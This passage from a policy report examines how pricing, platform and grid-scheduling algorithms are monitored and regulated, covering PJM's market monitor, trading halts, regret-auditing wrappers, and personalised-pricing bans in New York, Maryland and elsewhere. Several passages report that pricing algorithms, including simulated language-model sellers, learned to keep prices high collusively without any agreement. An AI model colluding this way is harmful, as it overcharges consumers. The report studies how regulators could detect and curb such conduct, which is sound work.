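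A monitor also has to discard old data. Cano and colleagues note that after t decisions, the latest one can move the overall average by at most 1/t. Suppose 2 per cent of a district's first 10,000 requests fail, followed by 10 per cent of the next 500. The overall failure rate rises only to about 2.4 per cent, while a monitor that used only the latest 500 requests would show 10 per cent.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes a monitor that assesses only the current run of a system whose workings are hidden, and reports a statistical margin of error. Predicting the long run is much harder. Cano and colleagues imagine a coin that always lands tails until some unknown toss and always lands heads afterwards. No number of recorded tails can show whether the switch is still to come.

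### Independent monitors of electricity markets

US regulators already require continuous monitoring of some wholesale electricity markets. PJM runs the grid and the markets in an area that spans 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its monitor, the company Monitoring Analytics, is independent of PJM's managers and board and of the companies that trade there. It watches those companies for market power and manipulation, and also watches PJM and its rules. Its work is mainly analytical, and only the federal regulator, FERC, can enforce the rules.

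One of the safeguards has most of the parts of a good monitor. PJM tests whether it could meet demand without a small group of large suppliers. If it couldn't, those suppliers could set their own price, so the fallback is to pay them based on their costs instead of their asking price. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) recommends that PJM apply this fallback to every supplier that fails the test. Monitoring Analytics first made that recommendation in 2024 and gives it high priority, but PJM has not adopted it. PJM has also not adopted two recommendations from 2018 about payments to power stations, or one from 2014 simply to document how it calculates certain prices.

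PJM takes the monitor's reports seriously enough to answer them. In its response to the previous report, PJM (2025) called the analysis "comprehensive and thorough" and encouraged others to use it to the extent they thought appropriate. But a monitor that can only make recommendations depends on others to act on them.

The standard the monitor applies matters too. The average energy price rose by 50 per cent in 2025, from $33.74 to $50.73 per megawatt-hour, and the monitor still judged the results competitive. It attributed 58.5 per cent of the increase to fuel and similar inputs and only 7.1 per cent to market power. Few outsiders could have produced that breakdown, and a regulator can see from it that breaking up suppliers would not have prevented most of the increase. However, households had to pay the higher price whatever its cause, and a test of competition does not measure whether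 they could afford it.

The monitor does report failures. PJM also holds capacity auctions, which pay power stations to be available in future years, and MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not* reports that the monitor found recent ones uncompetitive. Capacity cost $10.6 billion in 2025, up from $2.8 billion the year before. The monitor has no power to stop an auction itself, so it has to ask PJM. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from its demand forecast, and warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs.

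### Automatic trading halts

Stock exchanges use monitors that halt trading automatically, because trading programs can act in far less than a second and a committee would be too slow. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. Neither rule applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading until the next day. The 7 per cent rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, but nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

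A badly chosen threshold can make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both limits on the first day, and again three days later, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins, and because the limits were only two percentage points apart, the first halt may have led traders to sell before the market reached the second limit. Prices were already falling, so it is hard to say how much the rule contributed.

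Trading halts work for shares because most people can wait 15 minutes to trade. Pausing a pricing system could mean going back to last week's prices, which is also fairly safe. Pausing a system that runs an electricity grid is harder, because the grid has to keep running.

### A wrapper around a pricing algorithm

Chassang and Ortner propose a monitor that corrects a pricing algorithm as it works. The seller's algorithm recommends a price, and a second program, the wrapper, decides whether to charge it. The wrapper keeps a record of past costs, prices, profits and recommendations. For each cost c and each pair of prices p and p′, it estimates

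R(c, p → p′) = (1/T) Σ [πₜ(p′) − πₜ(p)],

where πₜ is the profit in round t, T is the number of rounds so far, and the sum covers the rounds in which the seller had cost c and charged p. This is how much the seller would have gained by charging p′ in those rounds, which is the idea behind calibrated regret. The wrapper makes the same estimate with the algorithm's recommendation in place of p′, and chooses prices so that all these regrets shrink towards zero.

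The seller in the earlier example has a cost of 2 and would earn 2.2 more a round at a price of 8 than at 10. If the algorithm keeps recommending 10, the wrapper occasionally tries other prices, measures higher earnings at 8, and charges 8 increasingly often. If the algorithm instead recommends 10 on busy days and 8 on quiet ones, and this earns more than any fixed price would, the wrapper follows its recommendations most of the time.

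A regulator wouldn't have to read, simulate or approve the algorithm. If every seller's regrets are small, none of them can be keeping prices high by punishing rivals that undercut them, because punishing a rival means giving up profit now. Honest sellers would eventually lose almost nothing.

The guarantee holds only as the number of rounds grows without limit. Chassang and Ortner leave open how long the wrapper would take to work in a realistic market, and which markets it would suit. The guarantee also assumes that competing means maximising current profit. But a new firm may have good reason to charge less at first to attract customers, and a factory with a long backlog may have good reason to charge more.

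A seller could also mislead the wrapper by entering a false cost, just as it could mislead the audit. An unwrapped seller might keep prices high by optimising against a wrapped rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that this can happen with no-regret algorithms in general. And because the wrapper optimises for short-run profit, it would not help the shopper without a car. If a shop had been keeping infant formula cheap out of goodwill, the wrapper would raise the price.

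Regulators could use fines instead. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) simulates a regulator that penalises language-model sellers for prices above the competitive level. The penalties cut profits most while prices stayed high, and shrank as prices fell. The researchers knew the competitive price because they built the market, but a real regulator would have to estimate it and would face the same uncertainty about costs.

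### Whether a person can really step in

A person may not have enough time to override the software, even though operators often say that one can. In February 2021 the frequency of the Texas grid fell so low that power stations would have begun disconnecting themselves after nine minutes. Grid operators cut enough load to stop this with about four and a half minutes left. That was enough time to carry out an existing plan, but far too little to work out a fairer one. Pricing software leaves even less time. If a platform quotes 100,000 fares an hour and a check takes 30 seconds, checking every fare would take more than 800 people working constantly. Staff can realistically approve the rules, set the limits and look at samples.

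People also tend to trust a computer's advice too much, or to stop looking for problems it hasn't flagged. Psychologists call this automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had people watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Those with an automated aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than people without one. But people can also ignore a computer's advice, as many participants did with their algorithm's recommendations in the pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues.

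An auditor can't learn much from the override rate alone. If staff accept 99 per cent of recommendations, the software may be excellent or the staff may be clicking "approve" without reading. To find out which, the operator can slip a few deliberately bad recommendations into the queue, with a safeguard to stop them taking effect, and count how many the staff reject. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays.

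Even an alert person with plenty of time may have no reason to intervene. A pricing manager whose bonus depends on revenue will mostly favour the prices that revenue-maximising software sets, and may override them only when they are too low. ZipRecruiter's managers did refuse to charge some customers the thousands of dollars that their model suggested, but an operator shouldn't count on such restraint. The person who can trigger the fallback should answer to someone outside the pricing or scheduling team, and should not lose pay for using it.

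### How operators adapt to being checked

Once an operator knows what a monitor measures, it has a reason to work on that and neglect the rest. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model a developer whose system causes several kinds of harm. An auditor publishes a statistic on each, with random noise added to protect the people in the data. The auditor has a limited amount of accuracy to share out among the statistics, and limited staff to follow up on them. Multiplying a harm's share of follow-up by a score for its statistic's accuracy gives its visibility, η. The developer then chooses its effort to

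minimise Σ ηⱼ × (harm j that remains) + cost of effort.

The developer therefore works hardest on the most visible harms. In one example, three harms each start at 1, and society cares three times as much about harm A as about B or C. The auditor can check all three equally, or give A 60 per cent of the follow-up and 80 per cent of the accuracy.

| | Equal checks | Checks aimed at A |
|---|---|---|
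| Effort on A, B, C | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.38, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Harm remaining in A, B, C | 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Total, with A counted three times | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Total, with all counted equally | 2.51 | 2.59 |

Aiming at A reduces the weighted harm by about 5 per cent. Burnat and Davidson emphasise a 17 per cent improvement, but their measure also credits the auditor for harm it can see. People affected by B or C end up worse off. That may be a reasonable trade if the weights are right, so the auditor should publish the weights and let those people dispute them.

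Burnat and Davidson also show that putting the most checks where the original harm is largest isn't always best. In their counterexample, two harms are equally large, but one statistic becomes reliable with less accuracy than the other, so moving some accuracy from the easier statistic to the harder one improves the result. In their simulations, an auditor who anticipated the developer's reaction did 13 to 20 per cent better on their measure than one who allocated checks by importance. These results come from theory and synthetic data, and Burnat and Davidson say that nobody has yet tested whether real developers respond this way.

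How often to check is a separate decision. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study people who might lie on applications for benefits or credit. Suppose an honest claim pays $60, an inflated one pays $100, and anyone caught inflating a claim pays a $400 penalty. If the agency audits a fraction p of the larger claims, lying pays 100 − 400p dollars on average. Auditing slightly more than 10 per cent of those claims brings this below $60 and removes the incentive to lie.

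They prove that, under their assumptions, an agency does just as well by announcing its audit rates in advance as by adjusting them after it sees the claims. This result is also only theoretical, and it assumes so many applicants that no single one can affect the overall pattern of claims. That would be false in a city with three ride-hailing companies.

In the formula, doubling the penalty allows the agency to halve the number of audits, but people may not respond this way. Chassang and Ortner cite evidence that frequent moderate penalties change behaviour more than rare large ones, partly because people find it hard to judge the chance of a rare event. They ask whether the same is true of firms, which is still an open question. If firms do respond like this, a regulator with a fixed budget would do better to make many small checks of an operator's logs than to save for an occasional large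 investigation.

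## What the law requires and forbids

An agency that wants to check an operator's logs needs a law that lets it see them. Laws on pricing, platform work and electricity mostly leave operators free to choose their objective function. Some require operators to tell people that software made a decision about them. Others let officials inspect operators' records, require operators to assess the effects of their systems, or forbid them to use certain data.

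### Telling customers that a price is personal

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price must show this notice beside it: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The act exempts insurers, financial institutions and discounts for existing subscribers. Ride-hailing companies don't need to show the notice if they use a rider's location solely to work out the fare from distance and time.

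The state's attorney general enforces the act, but must first send the business a letter and give it time to comply. A court can then impose up to $1,000 per violation, without proof that a customer lost money. These terms appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a bill that would delete them and replace disclosure with a ban. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, argued that the compulsory notice breached its members' right to free speech, but a federal judge dismissed its case in October 2025.

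The notice gives shoppers very little to act on. It doesn't show which data the seller used, what other people pay, or whether the price is higher or lower than usual, so someone who gets a discount sees the same words as someone who pays extra. A shopper with no other shop nearby will have to pay anyway. The notice is more useful to auditors, who can use it to identify sellers that personalise prices and then compare what different people pay.

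The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also focusing on disclosure. According to the law firm Wiley's *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity* (2026), the agency proposed a policy statement in August 2026 warning that companies may break the FTC Act if they use consumers' data to set prices without adequately informing them. Such a statement explains how the agency interprets existing law and creates no new duty. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first breach of the act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

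The FTC's power to inspect is stronger. It can order companies to hand over information for a study even in industries where it cannot enforce the law, such as air travel. In October it used this power to order nine companies to document how they set prices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said it also has active enforcement investigations into personalised pricing.

### Banning personalised prices

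Several states and cities have gone further since April 2026, but only Maryland's ban is in force.

| Place | What the ban covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food sold by large grocery shops and delivery services | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retail sellers and delivery services | Starts 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries and some household goods | Starts 1 August 2027 |
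| Seattle | Grocery chains with at least 20 shops worldwide | Starts 1 September 2027 |
| New York City | Most goods and services | Passed 12 November 2026, on the mayor's desk in early December |
| New York State | Most goods and services | Passed June 2026, unsigned in mid-November |

The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) bars shops of at least 15,000 square feet from using personal data to charge a particular consumer more for food that is exempt from sales tax, which includes most groceries. The ban doesn't cover promotions, loyalty benefits or price differences that reflect costs such as shipping. The attorney general's consumer protection division must give a seller 45 days to correct a violation before acting, and shoppers can't sue.

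The word "higher" leaves a large gap because the act sets no standard price to compare with. Suppose a shop wants to charge $4 for eggs to people who compare prices and $5 to everyone else. It could set the shelf price at $4 and add a dollar for people who don't compare prices, which the act forbids. Or it could charge each shopper the same amount as before by setting the shelf price at $5 and sending a dollar coupon to those who do, which looks like an exempt promotion.

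New Jersey bans surveillance pricing for groceries, and shoppers can sue over violations, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban with Private Right of Action* (2026). A violation is an unlawful practice under the state's Consumer Fraud Act, with exceptions for certain cost differences, openly offered discounts and loyalty benefits, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting 'Surveillance' Pricing for Groceries* (2026). Connecticut combines its ban with a duty to disclose personalised pricing. Consumer Reports considers Connecticut's law better than Maryland's in several ways, but still flawed.

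### New York's two broader bans

The New York State bill would ban any price that an algorithm sets, even partly, by using personal data to charge customers different amounts for the same thing. It would also ban businesses from collecting or sharing personal data for that purpose. The bill covers most goods and services, with exceptions for insurance, prices based on a person's creditworthiness and prices that other laws require.

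It restricts discounts much more tightly than Maryland's law does. A discount must come off a reference price that the seller has openly offered to the public for a substantial and recent period. A seller may tailor discounts to members of a loyalty scheme, to broad groups such as veterans and pensioners, or to customers with a certain purchase history. But the seller must disclose the conditions and give the discount to everyone who meets them, and generally can't combine purchase history with other personal data.

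Under these rules, the shop couldn't send its egg coupon to people whose browsing suggests they compare prices. It could send one to anybody who had bought nothing for two months, if it disclosed that rule. The pharmacy in the FTC's example could therefore keep excluding its regular customers from promotions in much the same way. Surge pricing would also remain legal, because the bill doesn't count location data as personal when a customer knowingly shares it and the company uses it to assess local supply and demand.

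The attorney general could seek refunds for customers and penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) reports that an earlier version also let individuals sue, but that legislators removed this right during negotiations. The firm's summary lists a duty to disclose dynamic pricing and larger penalties based on profits, but neither is in the Senate's final text.

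Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on the bill, which would take effect 180 days after becoming law. She had not signed it by 13 November, when Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reported that advocates feared she would sign it but weaken its wording through a procedure particular to New York.

New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for its own ban, which defines the practice in nearly the same words as the state bill and also permits genuine discounts. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection would enforce it, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote, but in early December the bill was still waiting for his signature, according to intro.nyc's tracking page, *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026). A city bill becomes law after 30 days if the mayor neither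 signs nor vetoes it.

### The case for bans

Supporters of a ban argue that disclosure leaves the harmful practice in place. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that shoppers are losing the advantage of anonymity when sellers set prices. A ban restores some of that anonymity without requiring each shopper to understand a notice or find a cheaper seller. It also protects people whose need makes them easy to overcharge. The city council cited a whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, since they might have no other way to get home.

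Prices can also depend on a shopper's location. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes how Target's app changed the price of a television by $100 depending on whether the shopper was inside the shop or in its car park. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit by California prosecutors over location-based prices, so prosecutors could challenge some of these practices before any state had banned them.

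Little public evidence shows how common personalised prices are, and many of the companies suspected of using them deny it. The best-known example, Instacart's price tests, doesn't fit the new laws well because the experiment didn't establish that the prices were personalised. In testimony for the city's ban, EPIC (2026) described the tests as surveillance pricing that would have cost an average household $1,200 a year, a figure that rests on extreme assumptions.

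New York State's bill might forbid random price tests, depending on how the software runs them. The bill defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a consumer or device. If the software used account numbers to keep each shopper in the same price group, the attorney general could argue that it had used personal data. If it drew a new random price at each visit, it might not need personal data. Legislators who wanted to stop these tests should have banned them explicitly.

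### Lost discounts and weak enforcement

Businesses mainly object that bans will take away discounts. In *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026), the Business Council of New York State agrees that companies shouldn't use surveillance to charge individuals more than the standard price, but argues that the state bill would also stop them from charging less. The Council was responding to an earlier version of the bill, and the final text allows many more discounts. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, raises the same objection to the city's bill and warns of conflicting local rules.

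Some people would probably lose out, since most of ZipRecruiter's customers would have paid less with personalised prices than at the best single price. New York's bill restricts the data sellers can use, allowing discounts based on purchase history but not on browsing. Such restrictions can also backfire, as they did in some of Dubé and Misra's simulations. However, a seller can replace many of the lost discounts with ones anybody can claim, and shoppers could not have relied on discounts they never knew about.

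The patchwork objection matters most to small online sellers, which would have to work out where each customer lives. Large companies may adopt the strictest rule everywhere, and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, who campaigned for the city's ban, expects some to do this.

Enforcement is a bigger weakness than the discounts, in part because the total fine depends on what counts as one violation. At the Safeway where eggs cost between $3.99 and $4.79, the shop could gain at most 80 cents by overcharging one shopper. If each overcharged sale were a separate violation with a $1,000 fine, overcharging would stop being profitable once the city penalised more than one sale in 1,250. Kim describes the city's fines as applying to each transaction, but the bill's official summary refers only to each violation. If a court treated a whole pricing campaign as one violation, a seller that overcharged 100,000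 shoppers by 80 cents each would gain $80,000 and pay a $1,000 fine.

An enforcer also has to prove that personal data affected the price, which screenshots usually can't show. The New York State bill doesn't require sellers to log the price they showed each customer or the data behind it, so a seller could change its software and keep no record of the old prices. Requiring these logs would make a ban far easier to enforce and would help auditors check the discounts that remain legal.

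### RealPage and the landlords' data

Personalised pricing laws restrict what a seller can learn about its customers, but the main legal dispute in rental housing is about what landlords can learn from one another. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each vacant flat. Landlords gave it non-public information, such as the rents on signed leases, occupancy and renewals. The software used data from competing buildings to calculate its recommendations. A landlord's staff could accept or reject them, and some landlords set the software to accept them automatically.

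The US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and added six large landlords to the case the following January. They alleged that landlords had agreed to share sensitive data and use the same pricing software instead of competing. This claim avoided the difficulty raised by the pricing algorithms in the simulations, which had made no agreement. The government treated the landlords' sharing arrangement as the unlawful agreement, so it didn't have to show that they had agreed on a particular rent. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

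RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and often did, that the software sometimes recommended lower rents to fill empty flats, and that rents were high because of a housing shortage. All of this could be true even if the software raised rents. A recommendation can influence a landlord who doesn't follow it exactly, and software that lowers some rents may still raise the average. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that renters in buildings that used pricing algorithms paid an average of about $70 a month extra, a figure that depends heavily on the council's economic model.

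In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement with the Justice Department, with no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. Its main terms were these:

- The software can't use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage can train its models on non-public data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
- The models can't estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
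- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or brought competitors' rents into line.
- A monitor appointed by the court checks that RealPage complies.

RealPage also agreed to help the government in its case against the landlords. By October 2025, landlords and other defendants had agreed to pay more than $141 million in a separate class action by renters.

The settlement restricts the data the software can use and some of its features, but the software can still maximise landlords' revenue. These limits should make it harder for one landlord to follow a rival's current rents through RealPage. They do less to address the problem in the simulations, where programs kept prices high without any secret data. Landlords publish many of their asking rents, so separate programs could track those rents and learn not to undercut each other. A regret audit could look for that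 behaviour, but a monitor who checked only for forbidden data would miss it.

In 2024, San Francisco became the first US city to ban landlords from using software that sets rents with competitors' non-public data. It also banned the sale of such software, and penalties go up to $1,000 per violation. The ban applies to every supplier, while the settlement binds only RealPage. It is also stricter and easier to apply because it has no exception for year-old data. But it applies only within the city, and software that uses only public rents remains legal.

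New York State closed that gap in October 2025 with a law against software that gathers rent data from several landlords and recommends what to charge, whether or not the data are public. RealPage sued the following month, arguing that the state was restricting lawful speech. The broader ban would stop more coordination, but it could also forbid a small landlord from using a program to summarise public advertisements, which a person could lawfully do by hand. Neither ban would affect a company that owned most of the flats in a district and raised rents using only its own records.

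### Explaining and reviewing decisions about workers

The EU Platform Work Directive of 2024 relies much more on disclosure and assessment. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms, and most of its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees.

A platform must tell workers which kinds of decisions its software makes or supports, including decisions about pay and the allocation of jobs. It must also describe the main factors in those decisions and their relative importance. A worker can ask for an explanation of an individual decision. Software alone can't suspend or close an account. If the platform suspends an account or refuses a payment, it must give written reasons, and the worker can demand a review by a person. The platform then has two weeks to reply.

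At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment, and must involve workers' representatives. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform has to change the system or stop using it. The staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform can't punish them for doing so.

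National data protection authorities enforce most of these rules, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rules also ban platforms outright from certain uses of data, including processing data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations and predicting whether someone will join a union.

These duties would have helped the drivers who had to reconstruct Uber's take rate from their own files. A platform would have to disclose that its software considers how readily a driver accepts low offers, if that was one of the main factors. But the directive doesn't explicitly require a platform to publish its objective function, and it sets no minimum pay or maximum take rate. A platform could disclose that its software pays each driver as little as the driver will accept, evaluate the system on schedule, and keep using it. The platform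 also leads the evaluation, so its value as a check depends heavily on how much the workers' representatives can see. On larger platforms, the representatives can bring in an expert at the company's expense.

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026. If a government is late, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform, so drivers for the same company can have different rights in neighbouring countries. The directive doesn't bind the UK, so drivers in London, such as Mehmet, still have to rely on data subject access requests and other UK law.

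### Safety rules for AI in electricity supply

The EU's main rules on AI in the electricity sector are about safety. The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing or operating the electricity supply. Developers of such systems have to manage risks, test for accuracy, record events automatically and make human oversight possible. They assess their own compliance before putting a system on the market. Companies that use the systems have to keep the logs for at least six months. National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

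These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

Much of the software that schedules a grid may not come under these rules. The act's introductory notes describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI model that detects an overheating transformer fits that description. A program that decides which power stations to run is harder to classify, because the grid needs a schedule to function, but a faulty schedule could also endanger people. The act also applies only to AI, and European Commission guidelines exclude some conventional optimisation software. A solver that minimises load shedding could therefore fall outside the act even if an AI model that chose the same power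 cuts fell within it.

Ofgem, the energy regulator in Great Britain, asks companies to aim for AI that is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. Its guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)*, recommends a clear strategy, named people who are accountable, independent challenge and regular review. This second edition, published on 13 May 2026, adds more on transparency and explanation because companies increasingly use AI in customer service, pricing and automated decisions.

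None of that advice is binding in itself, but the laws it refers to are. The advice is good practice that supplements existing rules, which Ofgem considers adequate for governing AI at present. Licensed energy companies must already meet their licence conditions, such as treating consumers fairly, and Ofgem can fine them for a breach. They must also obey the laws on data protection, equality, human rights, and health and safety. A company wouldn't break a rule merely by ignoring the advice on strategy, but it might breach its licence if its AI treated customers unfairly.

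Ofgem's guidance has a gap similar to the one in the EU act. Ofgem describes AI as impossible to fully test or explain, and distinguishes it from software with well-defined tasks, which engineers can test and explain. A conventional scheduler belongs in the second group, so the guidance barely covers it. But in the two-district example, a formula that engineers can fully test and explain still sends every cut to the same district.

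### Harms that break none of these rules

An operator can follow all these rules and still cause most of the harms described earlier. The table gives some examples.

| Harm | Closest rule | Why the rule may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| A seller raises its price for everyone, as ZipRecruiter did | Bans on personalised pricing | Every customer pays the same |
| Separate algorithms learn to keep prices high | Competition law and rent-software bans | The sellers made no agreement and shared no data |
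| Drivers wait longer between jobs, so their hourly pay falls | Platform Work Directive | The platform must assess working conditions, but no rule sets a minimum |
| One district loses power in every shortage | EU AI Act | The schedule keeps the grid safe |

The last case is the hardest to deal with under existing law. Suppose the software in the two-district grid counts as high-risk AI in the EU, and cuts 30 MW from district A every time the line overloads. It could be accurate, secure and under constant human supervision, and it would protect the line as its developer intended. The AI Act requires some users of high-risk AI to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights, and it gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but it exempts AI used in critical infrastructure such as electricity from both rules. A resident of district A would therefore have no right under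 the act to learn why the power keeps going off there.

Equality law might help if most of the people in district A belonged to one ethnic group. It would help less if they were simply poor, because poverty isn't a protected characteristic under Britain's Equality Act. An operator could also defend the cuts by arguing that sparing A would mean cutting twice as much power in B.

Emergency rules sometimes address fairness directly. Britain's Electricity Supply Emergency Code, which covers long shortages, provides for planned cuts that rotate among groups of customers and share the available supply as equally as practicable, while protecting certain essential sites. This resembles the fairness constraints researchers have tested on simulated grids, and the code applies whether a person or a program draws up the schedule. But it is meant for national emergencies, so it wouldn't help a district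 that lost power for an hour every week because of one overloaded line.
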